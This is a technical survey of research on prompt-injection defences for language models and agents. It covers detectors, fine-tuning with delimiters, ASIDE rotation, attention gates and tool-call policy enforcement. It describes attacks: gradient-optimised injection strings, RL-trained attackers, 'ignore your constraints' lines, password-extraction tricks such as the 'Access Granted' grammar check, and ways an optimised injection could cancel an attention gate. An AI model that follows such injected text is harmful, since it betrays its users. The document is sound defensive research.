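TaskTracker's success on harmful requests and jailbreaks shows that a detector can generalise beyond the wording it was trained on. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points out that TaskTracker's evaluation held out types of attack rather than whole datasets, whose examples may share a style or format. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary train-test splits overstate the area under the curve by several points compared with testing on a dataset left out of training. Abdelnabi and colleagues also saw TaskTracker's AUROC drop from 0.996 on their own test set to 0.934 on a private collection with longer documents, more languages, code and tool output. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

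Detecting injections is harder in agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, where the injections are in the output of tools such as a banking or messaging program. Attention Tracker's average AUROC over five models was 0.57, close to chance, compared with 0.97 on short prompts. Using AgentDojo examples to choose the attention heads raised it only to 0.62.

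The selection rule seems to be part of the reason. Attention Tracker keeps only heads that attend less to the instruction during an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, 42% of heads attended more to it, so the rule discarded any information they held. When Kawasaki and Lee gave every head a positive or negative weight, the average AUROC rose to 0.94. But the same method reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when they trained it on other data. They used only 51 AgentDojo examples, so these figures are rough, but they make it doubtful that one small set of heads can detect prompt injection in every setting.

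Classifiers that used the last layer's hidden states instead of attention transferred even less well. They scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but averaged 0.58 on other datasets. The test used only the last layer, which is probably not the best choice, since AEGIS worked best with layers near the middle of the network.

An attention weight is also an uncertain guide to what a piece of text does to the model. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, studied students who add commands to their answers to get higher marks from an automatic grader. In a case study of Qwen3-4B, they compared three defensive instructions and measured the average attention over all heads:

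| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it received | Reduction in attention to the injected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for manipulation | After the answer | 0.071 | about 28% |
| Final rules for grading | After the answer | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The instruction that received the most attention did not suppress the injected command the most. Position may explain this, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Only an instruction before the answer can therefore change how the model represents the injected command. The case study measured attention to the command, not the mark that the grader gave, so it does not establish which defence works best. But it does show why a defender should not treat attention to the right instruction as a measure of safety.

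Attackers who can optimise against a detector's scores get past it more often. In the hardest such test, BASIS caught 73% of successful attacks, down from 94%.

### Monitors in working systems

All of these detectors need access to a model's activations or attention weights. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but developers who use the model through an API do not. Zou and colleagues suggest that these developers run a small open model on the incoming text as a detector. This works for finding instructions, but the small model's activations cannot be used to determine how the assistant itself represents the email.

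The methods also differ in the computing resources they need. A linear probe adds almost nothing to a run the model is already making. Attention methods can use far more memory, because common software for fast inference does not store the full table of attention weights. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing it for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while the classifier that reads hidden states raised it to 2.2 gigabytes. They note that their method needs only the last token's row of the table, so better software could avoid most of the increase.

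Linear probes take so little compute that they can serve as a first filter. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* describes using a probe to screen the tool output that an agent reads and send anything suspicious to a slower second check. Every false alarm triggers an unnecessary run of that check, even if the alarm never reaches the user.

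## Building the separation into the model

Detectors leave the email assistant unchanged, so an attack they miss reaches the same model as before. A developer can instead change the model so it processes the attacker's line without carrying it out. The simplest way is to train it on examples of attacks. More ambitious methods change the architecture so the model receives each token's source as a separate input.

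### Training with delimiters

*StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, proposed structured queries, which keep the prompt and the data apart. Reserved delimiter tokens mark where each begins, and fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. The training set consists of ordinary tasks with accompanying texts. Some of the texts also contain an instruction taken from another example, but the target reply answers only the original task.

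SecAlign keeps the delimiters but trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, which contains an injected instruction. One reply answers the user and the other follows the injection. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model learns to avoid following the injection as well as to answer the user.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, compared StruQ's kind of training with SecAlign's. After either one, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The researchers then used gradients to search for a 100-token string that would make the injection work. The search succeeded 77% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with StruQ's kind of training and 13% with SecAlign's, even though it ran for only 50 steps against StruQ's and 200 against SecAlign's.

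### Shortcuts that fine-tuning teaches

A model can pass such tests without learning anything about roles, because the injected instructions appear only in the data in both training and testing. *The Illusion of Role Separation* checks for this using GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. In the test prompts, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made such a request. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints. They placed it either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system message, where it does.

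Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The model had become less sensitive to roles, but it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that put attacks only in user messages.

To see what models learn about roles, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each one, the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message is an instruction to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical". The test was very different from the training examples. The system message set up a password check, and the user tried to get around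 it or extract the system message. The table shows how often the model resisted these attacks.

| Stage | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| After training with swapped examples | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

One attack that still worked was a request to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and print it if correct. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in the training data, so the model seemed to treat it as a system instruction wherever it appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data produced the improvement in the last row.

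A second shortcut then appeared, in which the model treated whatever came nearest the start of the prompt as authoritative. When the password instruction came after general advice in the system message, such as "You are an AI assistant", the model often obeyed the user instead. In a simplified version of the attack, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same failure developed gradually when the researchers inserted blank tokens, and when they left the text alone and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position.

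Changing these position numbers also partly fixed the problem. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k+1$. The researchers gave it position $k+1+d$ instead, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and fine-tuned the model with this gap. For example, if the system message occupies positions 0 to 39, a gap of 512 moves the first user token from position 40 to 552. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

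With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to hijacking only from 33% to 37%. It also lowered Llama's resistance on one of the Gandalf sets from 90% to 85%. Gemma-2-9B improved from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. The gap also made both models less dependent on the start of the prompt. Training the delimiter embeddings had little effect.

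*The Illusion of Role Separation* warns that correcting shortcuts one at a time could go on forever, and SecAlign's history fits this warning. After its developers fixed its tendency to ignore whichever instruction came last, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, found other failures in the improved 70-billion-parameter model. When a message contained five worked examples followed by a question, the model often answered one of the examples instead of the question. With the examples, it scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, while the undefended model scored 56%. Without them, the two models were equally accurate.

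The same thing happened in conversations. A user asked about Thai food, then asked how to prepare a given food, with "Chewy Chocolate Chip Cookies" in the data field. The model wrote a recipe for Pad Thai. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model continued the recipe. The training data contained only single-turn conversations, so the model may have learned to follow the first instruction and treat everything after it as data.

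### A mark on every token

With delimiters, only a few tokens carry information about roles. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade in a long text. They add a learned vector to every token's embedding instead:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token, and $h_m$ is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for system, user, data or output. The email program sets $h_m$ because it tracks which text came from an email. So the token "forward" has a different embedding in the user's request than in the attacker's line. Wu and colleagues report that the share of attacks their models resisted rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on average on a benchmark of indirect injections and 18.68 points on a broader one.

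ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding's dimensions into pairs and multiplies each pair by the same matrix. For a token whose embedding has only two dimensions, with the invented values 3 and 1, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new vector is as long as the old one and at a right angle to it, since $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. Because every data token turns the same way, the angles between data tokens don't change, which preserves any information they carry about how the words are related. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with it. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples without any attacks, so that an improvement could not come from learning to recognise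 attacks. They compared the result with the same models trained on the same data with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was instruction and which was data.

ASIDE raised the SEP score in all six models, with gains ranging from 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Mistral's gain is the least convincing because its utility on SEP fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, and a model that follows fewer instructions can score well on separation without getting better at distinguishing instructions from data. Qwen3 8B is a better example because its separation rose from 45.3% to 71.4% while its utility rose from 58.9% to 66.3%. In that model, angles smaller or larger than 90 degrees gave lower separation.

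Attacks also succeeded less often on average with ASIDE. On BIPIA-text, which hides commands in emails, web pages, tables and documents, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On StruQ-OOD, which puts the command both before and after the data, it fell from 45% to 36%. Nearly all of the StruQ-OOD gain came from Qwen3 8B (45.3% to 7.6%) and Mistral 7B (24.3% to 10.8%). The other four models averaged about 50% with or without ASIDE, and the rate for one of them, Llama 2 7B, rose five points. ASIDE made no difference on average on RuLES, a set of direct attacks on simple rules, and it made Llama 2 13B slightly more vulnerable on BIPIA's code tasks.

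In the same comparison, segment embeddings brought almost no average improvement on the indirect attacks and didn't consistently raise the SEP score. The original study found substantial gains, but it used different models and training data, so the benefit may depend on how the model learns to use the added vector.

### What happens to the mark inside the model

Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To prevent the probes from relying on vocabulary, they replaced the data in half of the examples with an instruction from elsewhere. In the ordinary model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ASIDE, they were 100% accurate from the first layer and stayed more accurate than with any other method in later layers. With segment embeddings, which are added at the input, accuracy also started at 100% but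 later fell to about the level of the ordinary model.

The team also looked for a direction in layer 15 that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the ordinary model, 39% of the tokens in SEP's injected requests activated this direction, compared with 15% in the ASIDE model. For the rest of the data, the figures were 12% and 5%. ASIDE may make the model less inclined to interpret data as instructions. But in the ASIDE model, the direction was defined using examples in which only the other text had rotated embeddings, so it may partly detect the rotation itself. In that case, injected requests would activate it less regardless of how the model interpreted them.

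A third experiment avoids this problem. The team took 1,000 SEP items with the request in the data and gave the tokens of that request their ordinary instruction embeddings. The model then carried out the requests almost twice as often. Because nothing else changed, this is strong causal evidence that the rotation affects whether the model carries out a request. But removing the rotation could make the model attribute the request to the user, or simply make it more likely to obey. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test with a statement instead of a request, such as "my flight leaves on Tuesday".

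These experiments weren't designed for agents, and ASIDE has done badly on agent tasks. Shilov and colleagues adapted it to gpt-oss-20b, rotating all tool output, and tried several training recipes. With no attack present, the best version solved 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks. In 79 of the 95, it received no tool output. For example, when asked to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, it wrote that it was fetching the list but never called the function. When it summarised emails, it sometimes invented them. It turned a request for marketing videos from a property company into a request about property tax credits.

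The narrow training data is only part of the explanation. With a lighter form of fine-tuning on the same data, the model solved 64% of the tasks without the rotation and 8% with it. The model may need far more training on rotated text, including tool output, to process it as well as ordinary text.

### Renewing the mark at every layer

If the mark fades, the network can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh give each layer $j$ its own table $S_j$ of learned vectors, one for each level of privilege, and add the right one to every token's residual stream:

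$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's privilege level. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model. The table shows how often the gradient-based attack succeeded with each way of marking the text.

| Model | Training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Vectors at every layer |
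|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | StruQ's kind | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SecAlign's kind | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | StruQ's kind | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SecAlign's kind | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StruQ's kind | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SecAlign's kind | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Renewing the mark helped in every row. In Qwen it worked poorly at first, because that model's internal vectors are so large that the added ones hardly changed them. Starting with added vectors five times as large improved the defence. But every attack tried to make the model print "hacked!" in reply to a single message, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that reads many emails and calls functions.

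DRIP also edits internal representations. It is designed to stop the model from following a command in the content while keeping the command's information, which the model needs for a faithful summary. In *CachePrune*, Wang, Wu and colleagues rely more directly on specialised components, identifying neurons associated with following instructions and switching them off while the model encodes the context, so that it treats the context purely as data.

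### Gates on attention heads

Shilov and colleagues provide the closest test so far of whether research on specialised heads can support a defence. They reasoned that if some attention heads follow instructions and others do different work, a defence could keep the first kind away from untrusted text and let the rest process it. They gave every head its own adjustable gates and used training, rather than hand selection, to set how far each gate closed.

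The software assigns each token to a channel. System and user messages are trusted, along with the model's own output, tool output is untrusted, and the role tags form a third channel. Let $a_{nj}$ be the weight that a head at token $n$ would normally give to token $j$, and $c_j$ the channel of token $j$. The gated weight is

$$\tilde a_{nj} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_n c_j})\, a_{nj}}{\sum_{k \le n} \sigma(g_{c_n c_k})\, a_{nk}},$$

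where $\sigma(g)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and the attacker's line. With gates of 0.9 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights of 0.5 become 0.45 and 0.05, and after rescaling the user's request gets 90% of the attention. If all the text is in one channel, the gates cancel out and Llama behaves exactly as before. (In gpt-oss-20b this holds only approximately, because its heads can also direct attention to no token at all.)

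Training changes only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 of them, compared with 349 million trained parameters in SecAlign's version of the model. Both defences learned from the same kind of example, SecAlign's pairs of replies. The gated model kept nearly all of its accuracy with worked examples (55% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 56% for the undefended model) and did not drift back to earlier topics in conversations. It probably had less room to learn a shortcut because so few parameters were trained.

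For the main security test, the team used reinforcement learning to train several small models to write injections against different targets, then tried each of these attackers on every defence. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attacker, followed by results on two benchmarks for agents with tools.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Gated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 97% | 85% | 10% |
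| Trained attacker, gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Trained attacker, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b: attacks that succeeded | 23.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b: user tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-oss-20b: attacks that succeeded | 38.2% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-oss-20b: user tasks completed under attack | 47.3% | 53.6% | 38.8% |

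(The benchmark rows show one trained version of each defence. Other versions of the gated model complete more tasks but stop fewer attacks.)

The rates of 10% and 1% may make the gates look more effective than they are. An attacker that trains by trial and error needs some successes to learn from, and the one that trained against gated gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning succeeded in only 3.2% of its attempts. The 10% and 1% rates came instead from attackers trained against SecAlign. When attackers could use the model's weights and gradients, the gates did not prevent attacks, but reaching a 50% success rate took roughly three times as much computation as against the undefended model or SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B, a similar attack broke 12 of 20 examples without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates, but 20 examples are too few to rank the two defences.

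Shilov and colleagues also tried a single fixed gate for untrusted text in all heads. When this gate cut the attention weights on that text to about a quarter before rescaling, gpt-oss-20b completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. Cutting the weights to about a tenth reduced successful attacks to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of tasks, nine points fewer than with the learned gates. So it clearly matters where the gates close. But the learned gates could also vary between layers and between channels, so the comparison doesn't show whether they work because heads have different functions. A fairer control would be a gate that all the heads in a layer share but that can differ between layers.

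Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, and a minority learned to attend more to it. The team suspected that this minority helps the model notice injections, and tested gpt-oss-20b on a task where it had to summarise emails and report any hidden instructions. The undefended model reported 11% of them. With only the gates on the minority heads active, it reported 28%, which supports the idea. With all the gates active, it reported 3%, so the complete defence made the model less likely to warn the user about an attack than having no defence. It is still unknown whether the heads that attend less to untrusted text are the task heads from earlier studies, and whether those that attend more to it include retrieval heads.

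Role probe results are a further hint that the gates protect the model by correcting the perceived role of text. On AgentDojo, with the gates, the probes scored tool output much higher as tool output and injected text lower on Userness. However, the team trained new probes on the gated model, with tool text in the untrusted channel, so the probes could have learned to detect side effects of the gates. Their scores would then improve even if the model didn't use that information to decide what to obey.

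### Enforcement outside the model

CaMeL and FIDES leave the model unchanged and control what it can do. Shilov and colleagues say CaMeL enforces security policies on tool calls and information flow, even if the model remains vulnerable. In the email program, such a system might record that an address came from an email and block sending the inbox to any such address. If the injection gets the model to call the forwarding function, the program blocks the call. The protection depends on the records and the policy being right, and making the email more persuasive does not help the attacker. This protection is closer to a prepared statement than any mechanism inside the network is.

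The drawback is that somebody has to write the policy, and legitimate requests can violate it. If a user says "send the slides to the address in this email", information from an email determines where a message goes. The program then needs an exception or has to ask the user, and frequent questions would make the assistant tiresome to use.

CaMeL also offers no protection when the attack affects only what the model writes. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that makes an assistant tell its user "You have no new emails." This attack triggers no function call, so a policy on calls cannot block it. Separation inside the model could help here, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL or FIDES.

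### Attack rates on deployed models

Commercial models now resist many injections that work on open ones, but how often injections succeed depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Shilov and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attacker tries to trigger a particular tool call. With Luna at medium reasoning effort, the benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded, and injections from attackers trained against open models succeeded at most 6% of the time. An attacker trained against Luna reached a 36% success rate.

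The same team sent injections developed against gpt-oss-20b to several other models. The most effective set succeeded 91% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 90% against the older GPT-4o-mini. At medium reasoning effort, the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the GPT-5 models tested were 3% or lower, but at low effort the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 45%. The attackers had never practised on the models with low rates, and Luna's results suggest that such practice can matter a lot. Many of the targets are small, cheap models, so the rates may not apply to the companies' strongest ones.

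### Whether a model must obey a mark it can read

The marks from ASIDE and segment embeddings are both perfectly readable at the first layer. Injections still work against ASIDE, and segment embeddings hardly changed the success of attacks on average in the same study. In both cases, the later layers learn from examples what to do with the mark, and nothing in the architecture stops them from carrying out a marked request.

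A gate on attention is stricter, because it reduces a head's access to untrusted text regardless of its content, and an attacker cannot edit the channel label or the gate. But attention weights are exponentials of a score, so raising a token's score by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, cancels a gate of 0.1. An optimised injection might do this. Only a gate of zero would rule it out, and $\sigma(g)$ never reaches zero. The developer also could not set every gate to zero, because the assistant would then be unable to read the email it has to summarise.

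Information can also move from one channel to another. The gated model treats everything it writes as trusted. If the assistant's reasoning or summary repeats the attacker's request to forward the inbox, the copy is trusted as much as the user's words, and the heads that ignored the original can follow it. Kariyappa and Suh avoid this by giving the model's output the lowest privilege level, below the data. However, an agent has to act on plans it has written, and a model that fully applied this ranking would not treat those plans as instructions.
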